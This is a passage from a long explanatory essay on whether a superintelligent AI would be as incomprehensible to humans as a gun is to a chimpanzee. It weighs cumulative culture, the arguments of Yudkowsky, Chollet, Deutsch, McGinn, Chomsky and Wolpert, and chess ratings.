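| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Finding a hidden reward from the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Solving a problem after watching somebody else do it | 86 | 10 | 7 |

The pattern across tasks matters more than the overall percentages, which mean little in themselves because participants could guess the answers to some tasks but not others. The children and the chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks overall, though the chimpanzees were far better at using a stick. On the social tasks, the children got about twice as many right as the chimpanzees. The widest gap was in learning from a demonstration, where nearly all the children succeeded and nearly all the apes failed.

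Herrmann and colleagues concluded that the results did not support the idea of a general human advantage. They also raised the possibility that humans may be special in understanding causes they cannot see. The children did better on some physical tasks that involved working out a hidden cause, such as which container had made a noise, and other people's thoughts are hidden causes too. This understanding would be very relevant to guns, since someone watching can't see the pressure in the barrel or the bullet in flight.

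Critics have questioned what such tests measure. Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, object that researchers keep comparing Western children with captive apes that have had different upbringings and much less preparation for the tests, and then attribute the difference to species. The apes in the 2007 study had at least grown up in close contact with human carers. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tests to 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised that the monkeys did about as well as the apes. Either monkeys are as capable as apes or the tests are too coarse to detect some real differences. In the second case, a tie between children and chimpanzees is weaker evidence that their abilities are equal.

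The children's age is a bigger limitation for this question. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average. A child who ties with them at two and a half will, unlike them, be doing long division by the time she is ten. Herrmann and colleagues think this is because her social skills let her absorb what other people know, which then transforms the rest of her thinking. But the test shows only where the two species start, so its results are equally compatible with a human brain that goes on developing abilities of its own.

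### Three hundred thousand years without guns

The main objection to the anecdote is that having a human brain is not enough to know what a gun is. The oldest fossils that palaeontologists assign to our species are about 300,000 years old, and guns are less than 1,000 years old, so for well over 99 per cent of human history nobody knew what a gun was. A forager 100,000 years ago who met a modern hunter would have been in much the same position as the chimpanzee, despite having a human brain. A sudden improvement in that brain therefore cannot explain why guns appeared in the last thousand years.

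The stock of knowledge had changed. *Cumulative culture* is the knowledge and tools that each generation inherits and improves. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares it to a ratchet, a wheel that turns only one way, because people keep a useful improvement and build on it instead of having to rediscover it. No individual, however clever, could invent a smartphone, and few people could make even much older things unaided. One participant in the LessWrong discussion says they have a physics degree but don't know how to make bronze.

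Populations can also lose knowledge they have accumulated. According to the encyclopedia's entry, people in Tasmania lost complex tools that their ancestors had made, which Henrich explains by noting that a small, isolated population has fewer experts to learn from. The Tasmanian case shows that a population can lose capabilities without becoming less intelligent.

People can also improve a technology without knowing why it works, by copying whoever gets the best results. For example, people made gunpowder for centuries before anyone knew about oxygen. Researchers don't yet know how much cumulative culture depends on understanding causes, but clearly no one person conceived the whole gun in advance.

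In his book *Better without AI*, David Chapman, a writer and former AI researcher, turns this into an argument against the anecdote. A participant in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* quotes the passage, in which Chapman describes the usual reasoning that our intelligence gives us powers chimpanzees could never imagine, so a more intelligent mind would have powers just as far beyond us. He replies that "for hundreds of thousands of years humans were not more powerful than chimpanzees". Technologies that made a large difference began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, he says, apparently because of cultural evolution. The further leap that began with the industrial revolution almost certainly had nothing to do with innate intelligence either. He concludes that nobody really knows what role intelligence plays in developing science and technology.

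The person who started the LessWrong discussion had a similar doubt. Chimpanzees are cleverer than leopards, yet they do not control leopards or reshape the landscape to keep them out, and leopards quite often kill them. If intelligence alone brought power, we would expect the cleverest animal in a forest to control it. Humans and chimpanzees are the only pair in which the cleverer species has anything like this power over the other, and humans also have cumulative culture.

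Chapman overstates his case when he says that early humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. People had settled Australia and the Americas before anyone farmed, while chimpanzees never left Africa. Another participant in the discussion points out that early humans already depended on techniques such as cooking and grinding, which they had to learn from one another. Guns also suit Chapman's argument because they are so recent, but bows kill at a distance too and are tens of thousands of years older.

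His timing argument is sound: if power rose sharply while innate intelligence stayed level, a rise in intelligence did not cause the increase. But intelligence may still have been necessary for it, just as wheat needs fertile soil even though the soil yields none until someone sows it.

### Why chimpanzees have not caught up

Chimpanzees lack more than access to human culture. People have raised apes in homes and laboratories, surrounded by tools and language, and none of those apes has made a gun or anything remotely like one. A human child in the same house learns to talk, read and use machines she could never have invented. Since the ape and the child had similar access to human culture, the difference must lie largely in what each could learn from it.

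Kalan and Tennie report that contact with humans usually helps apes learn from others and makes orangutans more curious. Researchers have also trained chimpanzees to imitate on command, and brain scans before and after the training showed changes that matched their progress. Some of what looks like a fixed limit in a wild chimpanzee is therefore a lack of teaching, but nobody has found that more teaching brings an ape to a human level of ability.

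Wild chimpanzees have also had plenty of time to develop technology. Kalan and Tennie regard it as settled that chimpanzees have culture, though researchers still argue about how it differs from human culture. According to Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024), chimpanzees have been using tools for thousands and perhaps millions of years. No group has progressed from using sticks to making metal tools.

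Morgan and Feldman (2024) argue in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* that animal cultures also accumulate but eventually reach a limit, whereas human culture keeps going. Young leafcutter ant queens, for instance, carry a mouthful of their mother's fungus to each new colony, and have done so for so long that the fungus now differs genetically from its wild relatives. Humpback whale songs become more complex over time. The entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science casts more doubt on whether animals have cumulative culture at all, because the usual examples do not show a sustained increase in complexity. On either view, something keeps animals from continuing to build on their culture.

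Thomas Morgan suggests that animals may find it hard to imagine a long sequence of actions, or a goal that is only a step towards another goal. His example of such a sequence is making breakfast for his sons, which involves getting out the pots, then measuring and cooking, with smaller steps inside each of those. Making a gun takes far more steps. Somebody has to dig up ore to smelt iron, to forge a barrel, to contain an explosion that requires a separate supply of saltpetre. If Morgan is right, a chimpanzee lacks the capacity to hold such a plan in mind, even if somebody taught it the steps.

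Bodies and luck may also have played a part. A participant in the LessWrong discussion notes that elephants and killer whales also learn from one another, but their bodies are poorly suited to discovering fire. Chimpanzees have hands good enough to wield a spear, so anatomy explains less of the human advantage over them.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky

The most detailed argument over these points took place in 2017, after François Chollet, the creator of the Keras software for building neural networks, wrote an essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He complained that people who expect machines to rapidly improve themselves treat intelligence as a superpower that gives its owner almost supernatural control over the environment. In his view, intelligence works only as part of a larger system that includes a body and a culture. He cited feral children, who grow up without human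 company and, he wrote, effectively become animals and can never fully recover.

Yudkowsky answered him line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He called the remark about superpowers "a good description of a human from the perspective of a chimpanzee". Chollet had also said that intelligence is always specialised, so that an octopus is good at being an octopus and a human at being a human. Yudkowsky responded that the human's problem is much broader, which is why humans have walked on the Moon and octopuses have not.

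He compared culture to light when discussing feral children. The visual part of the brain fails to develop properly in a child who never sees, but nobody concludes that light contains the instructions for vision. Children have always grown up with light, so evolution could build a visual system that relies on it. They have also always grown up around other people, so evolution could build minds that rely on company. Feral children are therefore evidence that a human mind needs culture to develop, but they provide little evidence about how much of the finished mind came from culture.

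This is a good answer to Chollet, though Herrmann and colleagues, like him, expect that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human skills. If they are right, a human without any culture might not be much more likely than a chimpanzee to think of a gun.

Yudkowsky also argues that a machine might not need inherited knowledge. Human Go players learn from many past games and from stronger players, and even a very talented person who had to reinvent the game alone would lose to a professional. AlphaGo started from recorded human games, but less than two years later its successor, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed human players after three days of playing against itself, without using any of those games. He adds that humanity also had to teach itself, since "we didn't learn from aliens".

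That last remark is the stronger part of the argument. Human minds produced all of culture, though people sometimes speak of it as a separate ingredient that humans were lucky enough to find. The example of Go is less persuasive when applied to guns. A program can play millions of games against itself because the rules are known exactly and each game takes very little computation. Anyone who wants to learn how thick a gun barrel must be has to burst a few barrels or rely on records left by people who did.

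Elsewhere in the reply, Yudkowsky mixes inherited knowledge with differences in brains, as the anecdote does. He says that the people of 2017 had "magic" from the point of view of 1517, such as the air conditioner, and that a similar but much larger gap separates humans from chimpanzees. But the people of 1517 had the same kind of brain as the people of 2017, so the first gap consists entirely of inherited knowledge. The second gap may well be larger, but it also differs in kind, because it includes a difference in brains as well as knowledge.

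### Whether an AI would get the benefit of culture

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised the question of culture with Yudkowsky again in late 2021, in one of a series of conversations that MIRI published. They were discussing how suddenly AI might become very powerful. Ngo said he had once found it fairly convincing that AI would "foom" because humans had, meaning that human abilities had shot up by biological standards. He became less convinced after looking at how this had happened, because he thought it was partly due to a sharp cultural shift, and he did not expect anything similar when people train AIs.

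He explained why later in the conversation. Humans had no other intelligent species to learn from, so culture began abruptly when they became able to create it. If there had been such a species, humans would have picked up its culture bit by bit and developed more gradually. AI, by contrast, can learn from humans. Ngo added that until AI can do everything, people will keep doing whatever it cannot, which should also smooth out any jumps.

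Yudkowsky agreed that some causes of the human leap would be missing, but said that AI would have others that humans lacked. Nobody can enlarge a brain or join several together, but people could run more and more of an AI. He compared this to "communication between humans, but squared". Ngo objected that it was then difficult to get more out of a trained neural network by giving it more computing power. Developers have since built models that do better on hard problems when they use more computation on each answer, which weakens this objection.

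Yudkowsky also thought that Ngo had drawn the wrong lesson from human history. Human abilities grew much faster after a threshold that had to do with communication or culture. The wrong lesson, in Yudkowsky's view, is that this was a unique event in a complicated story and that the story of AI will be simple. He argued that AI's story looks simple only because nobody knows it yet, and that it will probably have strange thresholds of its own. This is a fair warning against expecting smooth progress, but it gives no reason to think that any particular threshold would matter as much as culture did.

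Several people in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* argue that culture will favour AI anyway. Language models train on more text than any person could read. A baby takes 20 or 30 years to become an expert, and the expertise dies with its owner, but an AI could copy itself in minutes and share what it has learned with every copy. If power comes from accumulating knowledge, a machine that accumulates it faster should become more powerful, so Chapman's history would not be reassuring.

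The person who started the discussion accepted that AI would probably be much better than humans at accumulating knowledge, but doubted that this would make as big a difference as the original change from hardly accumulating it to doing so well. Another participant went further, saying that one either accumulates culture or does not, so only speed is left to improve. Speed could still matter a good deal. As somebody suggested, a person awake for only one day a month would soon be overwhelmed by what everyone else had done in the meantime.

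### Two differences in one story

The chimpanzee differs from the hunter in its brain and in what it has had the chance to learn. Telling which difference explains its failure would require changing them one at a time.

| | Before modern knowledge | With modern knowledge around them |
|---|---|---|
| Human | A forager 100,000 years ago has no notion of a gun | A person today can understand a gun, and build one with help |
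| Chimpanzee | A wild chimpanzee has no notion of a gun | An ape that humans have raised learns more than a wild one, but not how a gun works |

The anecdote compares a wild chimpanzee with a person today, who are at opposite corners of the table. In the left-hand column, having a human brain makes no difference to whether anyone has thought of a gun. In the right-hand column, it matters because only the human can learn how a gun works. The two causes combine more like multiplication than addition, so it makes no sense to ask what percentage of a gun is due to intelligence.

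Early humans failed to *foresee* guns as completely as chimpanzees did, so that failure is mostly a matter of inherited knowledge. Failing to *understand* guns after seeing them is mostly a matter of capacity, since people born into foraging societies have learned to use and repair rifles within a lifetime and no ape has. In the terms used earlier, the gun was unimagined for early humans, while its workings are probably unintelligible to a chimpanzee. A chimpanzee can still grasp that a gun is dangerous, since an animal that can weigh a rattle against a glimpse of food can presumably learn to run from a gunshot.

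Which of the two gaps a machine would open matters to an argument about superintelligence. An AI that had only read more and learned faster than people would be ahead of us roughly as a later century is ahead of an earlier one. Its inventions might be beyond anything we had imagined, but we could learn about them as the forager's descendants learned about rifles. The chimpanzee comparison would fit only if the AI also had some capacity that no amount of teaching could give us. Vinding doubts that another such step exists, since he thinks humans have already gone from zero to one.

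## Whether the step from chimpanzee to human could happen again

Urban's case for another such step rests on a drawing in his Wait But Why post of a staircase with humans above chimpanzees and many empty steps above humans. He calls a machine two steps above us "only slightly superintelligent", yet thinks its advantage over us would be as vast as ours over chimpanzees. In his view, a machine near the top would be as far above us as we are above ants, and could spend years trying to teach us the simplest part of what it knew and fail. Urban also expects the climb to speed up. A machine might take years to rise one step from the chimpanzee's, but only hours to rise another once it was two steps above us.

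He makes three assumptions. The first is that all minds belong on one scale. The second is that the steps on this scale are equal, so that going two steps up from a human is the same sort of change as going from chimpanzee to human. The third is that the scale extends far enough above humans for this sort of change to happen repeatedly. Someone who rejects all three can still expect machines to outperform people at almost everything, but has no reason left to accept that people couldn't understand a machine's explanations.

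### One scale for all minds

In WIRED, Kelly (2017) listed five assumptions behind the fear of a takeover by superhuman AI and found no evidence for them. One is that intelligence has a single dimension, along which a machine could pass us. Against this, he pointed out that a squirrel, the animal Yampolskiy uses to illustrate helplessness, can remember for years where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do.

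The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) develop the objection in more detail in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and no natural way to weigh them against one another. Two people could sort all tasks into types, weight the types in equally sensible ways, and give the same machine very different overall scores. For instance, making sense of a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but it is not obvious that this belongs in the same score as solving word puzzles.

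Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the usual human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar intelligence" and the pattern they expect from AI "strange intelligence". A strange intelligence might far surpass people at one task and then make a mistake that hardly any person would, such as taking a strawberry for a toy poodle. They do not think such a mistake proves that the machine is stupid, since people fall for optical illusions that might look just as ridiculous to a machine. They also do not think a high IQ score proves that a machine is intelligent in general.

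If they are right, "two steps above humans" has no definite meaning. But one agent can outclass another even without a single scale. If a machine beats the best people at 990 tasks out of a thousand, it comes out ahead under almost any weighting of the tasks. A superintelligence would by definition be in roughly that position. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that anyone will build such a system. They expect people to keep some advantages for as long as human brains and AI work differently. This prediction does not follow from the difficulty of combining many abilities into one number.

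The University of Sydney's *Experts say we are not yet in the AI singularity* (2026) makes a bolder objection under the heading "A ladder that doesn't exist". It argues that human intelligence is inseparable from having a living body with needs and wants, so it is a mistake to talk of AI surpassing it. But a machine can work differently from a person and still do the same task better, just as a crane has no muscles but lifts more than any weightlifter.

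Giving up the picture of intelligence as a staircase does not make machines less surprising. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that the stranger an intelligence is, the more easily people will fail to appreciate what it is doing. Their evidence comes from programs that label images. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that no person notices, and the program then gives it a wildly wrong label. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see. Many people had taken the wrong labels as proof that the programs understood nothing. People did not have to be less intelligent than the programs to miss those features. They had not imagined the features but could understand them, because researchers found them by experiment and could then explain them to everyone else.

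### What chess ratings show

Vinding quotes one numerical scale of minds that gives a rat 30, a chimpanzee 60, a village idiot 90, an average person 98 and Einstein 100, with future AI perhaps hundreds of points higher. This puts all of humanity in a narrow band near the bottom. To see whether any real ability follows this pattern, he looks at chess, where players have numerical ratings.

Chess organisations use the Elo system, which predicts how two players will score against each other from the gap between their ratings. An early beginner has a rating of about 300 and a novice about 800. Magnus Carlsen reached 2882, the highest rating of any person, and Vinding cites estimates that the best possible machine would have about 3600. Carlsen's peak is therefore more than 2,500 points above an early beginner but only about 700 below the best possible machine. The history of computer chess also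 suggests that the human range is wide. Computers first beat novices in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion until 1997, when they had about a million times more computing power.

Vinding admits that chess is a limited game and does not represent the full picture. The limits are severe for this purpose. If a player is *d* points weaker than the opponent, the expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

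1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)).

A player rated 700 points below an opponent has an expected score of less than 2 per cent, so a gap that looks short on the scale is enough for the best human in history to lose almost every game. The ceiling is also specific to chess, which has a board of 64 squares and no result better than a win. Nobody knows of a comparable limit on what an agent could do with chemistry or persuasion. Even in chess, the height of the ceiling is doubtful. The strongest programs are already rated at around 3600, though those ratings come from games against other programs, and ratings from separate groups of players are not strictly comparable.

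Chess ratings also leave out chimpanzees, which cannot learn the rules. Even the worst beginner has already made the step from chimpanzee to human that the analogy is about. The ratings are therefore some evidence against placing all humans within ten points on a hundred-point scale, but they don't show whether a machine could do something as far beyond humans as chess is beyond chimpanzees.

### Gains that happen only once

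Vinding's main argument is that humans gained two things that chimpanzees lack altogether, and that nobody can gain them a second time.

The step from chimpanzee to human brought symbolic language, which lets people represent complicated ideas and pass them on. Any educated person can learn about the history of life, the probable future of the universe and the limits on space travel, but no chimpanzee can. Physicists can already predict the motions of the planets very accurately, so a better mind could improve these predictions only slightly, and could not repeat the change from having no physics to having some. Likewise, biologists can discover evolution by natural selection only once.

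The other gain is technology that each generation improves. Vinding measures part of this change by energy use. An animal has the energy from its food, whereas humanity now uses hundreds of quintillions of joules a year from other sources. A later civilisation might use vastly more, but he would call this a difference of quantity. Both gains built up over thousands of years through culture as well as changes in the brain.

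His point about language exposes a weakness in Urban's story. Urban says that a machine two steps up could not make us understand even if it tried to explain. But nobody can try to explain a skyscraper to a chimpanzee in the same sense, since they share no language. The chimpanzee cannot follow explanations at all, so we cannot infer from its failure how a listener who can follow them would do with a much cleverer teacher.

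However, earlier steps could also happen only once. At some point, an animal first learned from experience instead of acting only on instinct. An observer at the time might have concluded that later animals could only learn faster. Then language appeared, which was a new ability rather than faster learning. Vinding gives good reason to think that the next great step will not be acquiring language, but much less reason to think that there is no next step.

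To close this gap, he needs a reason to think that language is special in a way that learning from experience was not. The economist Robin Hanson gave one in 1998. Vinge had written that superhuman minds would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Hanson answered, in a passage that Vinding quotes, that goldfish fail to understand humans mainly because they "seem incapable of any abstract comprehension". He thought that a mind's ability to understand the general nature of another depends on whether it can think abstractly at all and on how much it knows about minds. Humans, unlike goldfish, can think abstractly and have learned about minds from computer science, neuroscience and the study of animal behaviour.

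In *Incomprehensible Minds*, a message to a mailing list, Hanson (1998) described using these sciences to imagine a "zoo of possible minds", each with its own strengths, and to work out when somebody might want to build each kind. He rejected the idea that all the important minds would lie outside the zoo. He did not claim that anyone could foresee every detail, and expected prediction to fade into a "fog of possibilities", as it usually does. He admitted to being "seduced by the apparent generality" of human language and computation, but thought that with enough people and time, humans could understand almost anything important.

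Vinge replied that he had no decisive argument against Hanson. He still felt intuitively that superhuman minds would be unknowable, but over the years he had come to find a view like Hanson's more plausible.

Another member of the list, James Ganong, preferred to compare people facing superhuman minds with children trying to fathom adults, and concluded that nothing meaningful could be said about such minds. Hanson drew the opposite lesson in *Human Speculation on Posthuman Minds & Motives*, written a day after his message about the zoo. Children work at understanding adults full time, and nearly all of them succeed. They are a better comparison than goldfish because they have language, but they succeed partly because their brains grow. A child who stayed four would never understand a mortgage, even after decades of asking questions. Hanson's reply works if people can grow similarly, through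 tools or changes to their brains, and is weaker if they can't.

Ramez Naam, a technologist and writer, tried the approach on an extreme case, a Matrioshka brain, which is a hypothetical computer that surrounds a star and uses all its energy. In the passage Vinding quotes, Naam says he can calculate how much computing it could do before the star died. If several such brains formed a network, he could also say how long messages between them would take, because nothing travels faster than light. Even between neighbouring stars, messages would usually take years. He would also expect patterns of information inside the brain to compete for resources, because these are finite, and he would use game theory and evolutionary theory to describe the parasites and alliances that might result.

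Naam's example refutes Urban's remark that there is "no way to know" what a superintelligence will do, at least if Urban meant it literally. Naam can put an upper limit on the number of calculations a machine could perform, and a chimpanzee knows nothing comparable about humans. But he can't infer from that limit a single invention the calculations would produce. Someone who knew physics well in 1800 could have worked out how much heat a tonne of coal gives off, but would have had no idea that people would one day use coal to power computers. Naam's argument therefore counts against unintelligible minds, but a superintelligence could still have many capabilities nobody has imagined.

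### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch goes further than Hanson and Naam. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he argues that humans are "universal explainers". This claim, called *universality*, is that a mind able to reason and use language without limit can in principle understand anything that can be explained.

Deutsch compares explanation to computing. Early calculating machines each did one fixed job, but a machine that can store and follow any set of instructions can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Later computers are only faster and have more memory. Deutsch thinks that explanation has a similar threshold and that humans have crossed it. A Fourmilab review of the book calls the arrival of the human brain a "phase transition" in the Earth's history, after which people could in principle explain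 everything, either by persisting with guesses and criticism or by building whatever tools they needed. If that is right, a machine could find explanations faster than people do, but it could not find any that people could never reach.

In the book, Deutsch responds to the astronomer Martin Rees, who had suggested that some aspects of reality might be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if our brains lack only speed and memory, "we can understand the aspects in question with the help of computers", as people have long done with pencil and paper. If our brains lack something that no computer could supply, Deutsch thinks Rees is in effect saying that the world cannot be explained, which Deutsch regards as no better than an appeal to the supernatural. A participant in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a discussion on LessWrong,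 quotes the passage about speed and memory.

The second half of this reply is much weaker than the first, because something that humans could never explain might still be explainable. No chimpanzee can understand quantum theory, but that doesn't make it supernatural. Deutsch would answer that humans, unlike chimpanzees, are universal explainers, but whether humans are universal explainers is the point in dispute.

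The comparison with computers does not settle the question either. Mathematicians have found universal computers far simpler than an insect's brain, so being a universal computer is not enough to understand physics. People must have something more, and Deutsch needs a separate reason to believe that nothing lies beyond it. One of the LessWrong participants also objects that the comparison itself fails, because a truly universal machine needs infinite memory, which no human has. Nobody can wipe and reload a brain like a computer either, so people might always be stuck with some built-in way of seeing things.

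Another objection, in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, is that people could not notice an exception to universality, because they would have to think of something that no human can think of. Everything people have explained so far is equally consistent with universality and with a mind that can explain only some things and never notices the rest.

### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn named the opposite view *cognitive closure* in his 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* A mind is closed to an idea if its makeup prevents it from ever grasping that idea. McGinn wrote that a monkey may grasp what a rat cannot, and a human what a monkey cannot, and he saw no reason why the series should end with humans.

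He also offered a candidate for an idea that is closed to humans, which is how the brain produces consciousness. His argument runs as follows:

1. Some natural property of the brain produces consciousness.
2. People know consciousness by introspection, which reveals nothing about the brain.
3. People know the brain by perception, which reveals matter arranged in space but no consciousness.
4. Concepts that people build from either source will not reach the property that connects the two.
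5. So humans cannot grasp that property, although a mind of another kind might find it simple.

McGinn can say where the idea would fit but not what it is. This is as close as anyone has come to a human equivalent of the chimpanzee and the skyscraper. Step 4 is the weak point, because physicists have often used mathematics to form concepts that neither introspection nor perception gave them, such as curved spacetime. They might do so again for consciousness. People have also been studying the brain in detail for less than two centuries, so their failure to explain consciousness may mean only that the problem is hard.

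*What Kind of Creatures Are We?*, by the linguist Noam Chomsky, discusses the limits of human understanding. For decades he has distinguished *problems*, which human minds can solve, from *mysteries*, which they cannot. He argues that a child can learn a language from scattered bits of speech because her brain has a structure suited to human languages. The same structure must make other things hard or impossible to learn, just as the genes that give an embryo arms also keep it from growing wings. His standard example is a rat, which can learn a complicated maze but never one where it must turn at every prime number, because it has no concept of a prime. Humans are animals too, so Chomsky expects that some things are beyond our understanding in the same way.

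Chomsky is persuasive that the human brain has limits, since it would be odd if it had none. But people may be able to reach everything their brain's structure rules out by another route, just as they fly in aircraft without having wings. A person who could not work out the prime numbers could still use a list of them, whereas a rat cannot use such a list to make up for its lack of arithmetic.

Chomsky also uses the history of physics to ask what understanding means. Isaac Newton thought it absurd that one body could pull on another across empty space, yet his own theory described exactly that. Later physicists stopped expecting the world to make intuitive sense and settled for theories that they could understand. Humans reached a limit more than three centuries ago if understanding means having an intuitive grasp of how nature works, but not if it means having a theory that they can follow,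 test and use.

### Wolpert's billions of species

In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022), David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute tries to judge how likely it is that such limits exist. He begins with the brain's energy use, which is higher per gram than that of any organ except the heart and liver. Natural selection should therefore leave an animal with no more intelligence than it needs. If a complete science required some ability that didn't help hunter-gatherers on the savannah, humans would lack that ability.

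Wolpert himself raises the obvious difficulty that particle physics was no help on the savannah either, yet humans can do it. He suggests that tools, writing and culture extended abilities people already had. But this may not have added any new kinds of ability. If it did not, people could extend their science forever and still miss whatever required a different sort of mind.

Wolpert next makes a statistical argument. He says that every other species that has ever lived lacked some of the abilities needed to understand physical reality completely, because human science includes things that no member of those species could grasp. We cannot tell whether humans have all of these abilities. But since billions of species have lacked some of them and none is known to have had them all, Wolpert concludes that ours is overwhelmingly likely to fall short too. He calls this an "admittedly crude" argument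 along the lines of Laplace's law of succession, and he does not give a probability.

The figure is easy to work out. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wanted to know how confident one should be that something will happen again when it has happened on all *n* occasions so far. He assumed that, at the start, every underlying rate *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The probability that it happens next time is then

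∫₀¹ *p*ⁿ⁺¹ d*p* ÷ ∫₀¹ *p*ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2) ÷ 1/(*n* + 1) = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

Here, each "occasion" is a species, and what happens each time is that the species falls short.

| Species that fall short, with no exceptions (*n*) | Probability that humans do too | Chance that humans are an exception |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1 in 2 |
| 10 | 11/12 | 1 in 12 |
| 30 | 31/32 | 1 in 32 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.999999999 | about 1 in a billion |

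The last row overstates the evidence because it counts every species as a separate case. Chimpanzees and bonobos inherited nearly the same brain from an ancestor that lived within the last few million years, so once we know that chimpanzees fall short, we learn almost nothing from finding that bonobos do too. The same is true of the hundreds of thousands of beetle species. If all the species in that row amounted to only 30 independent cases, the chance that humans are an exception would rise from one in a billion to about 3 per cent. The result depends almost entirely on the number of independent cases, which nobody knows.

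A worse problem is that Laplace's rule applies only if we know of nothing that sets the next case apart. Suppose we ask instead whether a species can prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Every species except ours fails, so the rule again puts the chance that humans can do it at about one in a billion, yet Euclid wrote down a proof more than two thousand years ago. Humans are clearly an exception in abstract reasoning, the ability that matters here, so the failures of other species are a poor guide to what humans can do with it.

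Testing every species against human science makes this worse. Wolpert concludes that other species cannot understand all of reality because each fails to grasp something in human science. He is right about them, but humans pass this test automatically because it covers only what humans already understand. He wants to know whether humans would fail some other test, and billions of failures on this one cannot show that.

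Without the arithmetic, Wolpert's argument is roughly Chomsky's, that every other brain has limits and ours came from the same process. His second statistical argument suits machines better, because it concerns future minds rather than present ones. Except during mass extinctions, the range of mental abilities among living things has only grown. If that continues, some future minds will have kinds of ability that no species has now. This seems likely enough, but people can sometimes understand an ability they lack. Bats find their way by echoes, which hardly anyone can do, and biologists understand very well how they do it.

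### Paramecia and questions

A paramecium, a single-celled pond organism, cannot answer questions about physics, understand them, or even conceive of there being such a thing as a question. Wolpert asks whether there are "cognitive constructs" as basic as questions and answers that people would need in order to understand reality but could never imagine.

Wolpert distinguishes what humans cannot imagine from what they merely do not know. Nobody will ever know how many cells a particular dinosaur had, but everyone understands what it would mean to know. He also sets aside the logician Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent system of mathematics powerful enough for arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Mathematicians can describe that limit precisely, so it is not beyond their imagination. The cases that remain are very close to unintelligible ideas, and Wolpert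 can illustrate them only with a creature far less intelligent than humans, as Conitzer did with ants.

Wolpert suspects that humans might have a blind spot about what symbols can express. Every statement and proof in mathematics, like every sentence in a human language, is a finite string of symbols from a finite list. Some writers think it wonderfully lucky that language suits the laws of the universe so well. Wolpert imagines a cynic asking whether an ant, which can describe the world only in scent trails, would congratulate itself on living in a universe made of scent trails. People may find that symbols capture everything only because they cannot notice what symbols leave out.

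This directly challenges Hanson and Deutsch, who both rely on the generality of language. But it is an awkward basis for a warning about AI, because a digital computer also only manipulates finite strings of symbols. If no such string can capture some part of reality, a computer can't capture it either. Damien Sullivan, whose message Hanson was answering in 1998, had noticed a similar problem. He wrote that people expect to be able to build a mind because computers can in principle carry out any computation, but then assume that this mind will do something beyond computation.

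Wolpert's essay also describes endless hierarchies of imaginary computers. Each computer can consult an "oracle" that instantly answers questions no computer below it can settle. Nobody knows how to build an oracle, so humans and any AI that runs on ordinary chips would be on the bottom level.

Humans and the machines they build may therefore be unable to understand the same part of reality. The comparison with chimpanzees requires both a limit on human understanding and a machine that can exceed it.

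### Understanding in principle and in practice

A machine could easily exceed the limit on how much a human can take in. Some ideas may be expressible in ordinary symbols, and so open to humans in Deutsch's sense, but far too long for anyone to read. Someone who read 300 pages every day for 60 years would get through about 6.6 million pages. If a machine's explanation ran to ten million pages and nobody could shorten it, no person would live to finish it. The explanation would be intelligible in principle, because a reader with unlimited time could finish it, but that would make no practical difference to actual people. A participant in the LessWrong discussion of Deutsch writes that "quantitative limitations amount to qualitative limitations in this case."

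Short-term memory may be a tighter limit than lifespan. Wolpert notes that people can hold only about seven items in mind at once, a trivial number for a computer. If understanding an idea required seeing how fifty things fit together at once, a person could check each connection without ever understanding the idea.

Deutsch's answer is to use tools, and the philosophers Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry have developed a version of it against McGinn. In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), they distinguish representing something accurately from grasping it intuitively. Physicists can write down quantum mechanics and make extremely precise predictions with it, although many say they cannot picture what it describes. Vlerick and Boudry think McGinn shows at most that an answer to the problem of consciousness might never feel satisfying, not that people could never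 write down the right theory.

In later work with the physicist Taner Edis, they add that McGinn and Chomsky focus too much on the unaided brain. People think with the help of writing, diagrams, instruments, computers and one another. They can combine these aids in endless ways and keep inventing more. Anyone who claims that a question is forever beyond humans would have to show that no possible combination of them would help answer it, and nobody has shown that for any question.

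Good tools store what people cannot hold in their heads, and they can also make ideas simpler. Multiplying large numbers in Roman numerals is laborious, but modern notation made it simple enough for ten-year-olds to do without being any cleverer than before. If a machine could find a similar shortcut for its ten million pages, people might be able to follow them.

There is no guarantee that a shortcut exists. Counting shows that fewer than one in a thousand strings of ones and zeros of a given length can be shortened by more than ten digits, because there are too few short descriptions for all of them. But a typical string is random and explains nothing, while useful ideas contain patterns, which make shortening possible. Nobody knows how far a superintelligence's most advanced ideas could be shortened.

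It is also unclear who understands a result when a tool produced most of it. Deutsch likes Einstein's remark, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." The LessWrong participant who quotes the passage replies that the pencil helped Einstein because the important results returned to his head, where he could reason with them. If they had stayed on the paper, the understanding would have belonged to Einstein and the paper together, or to nobody.

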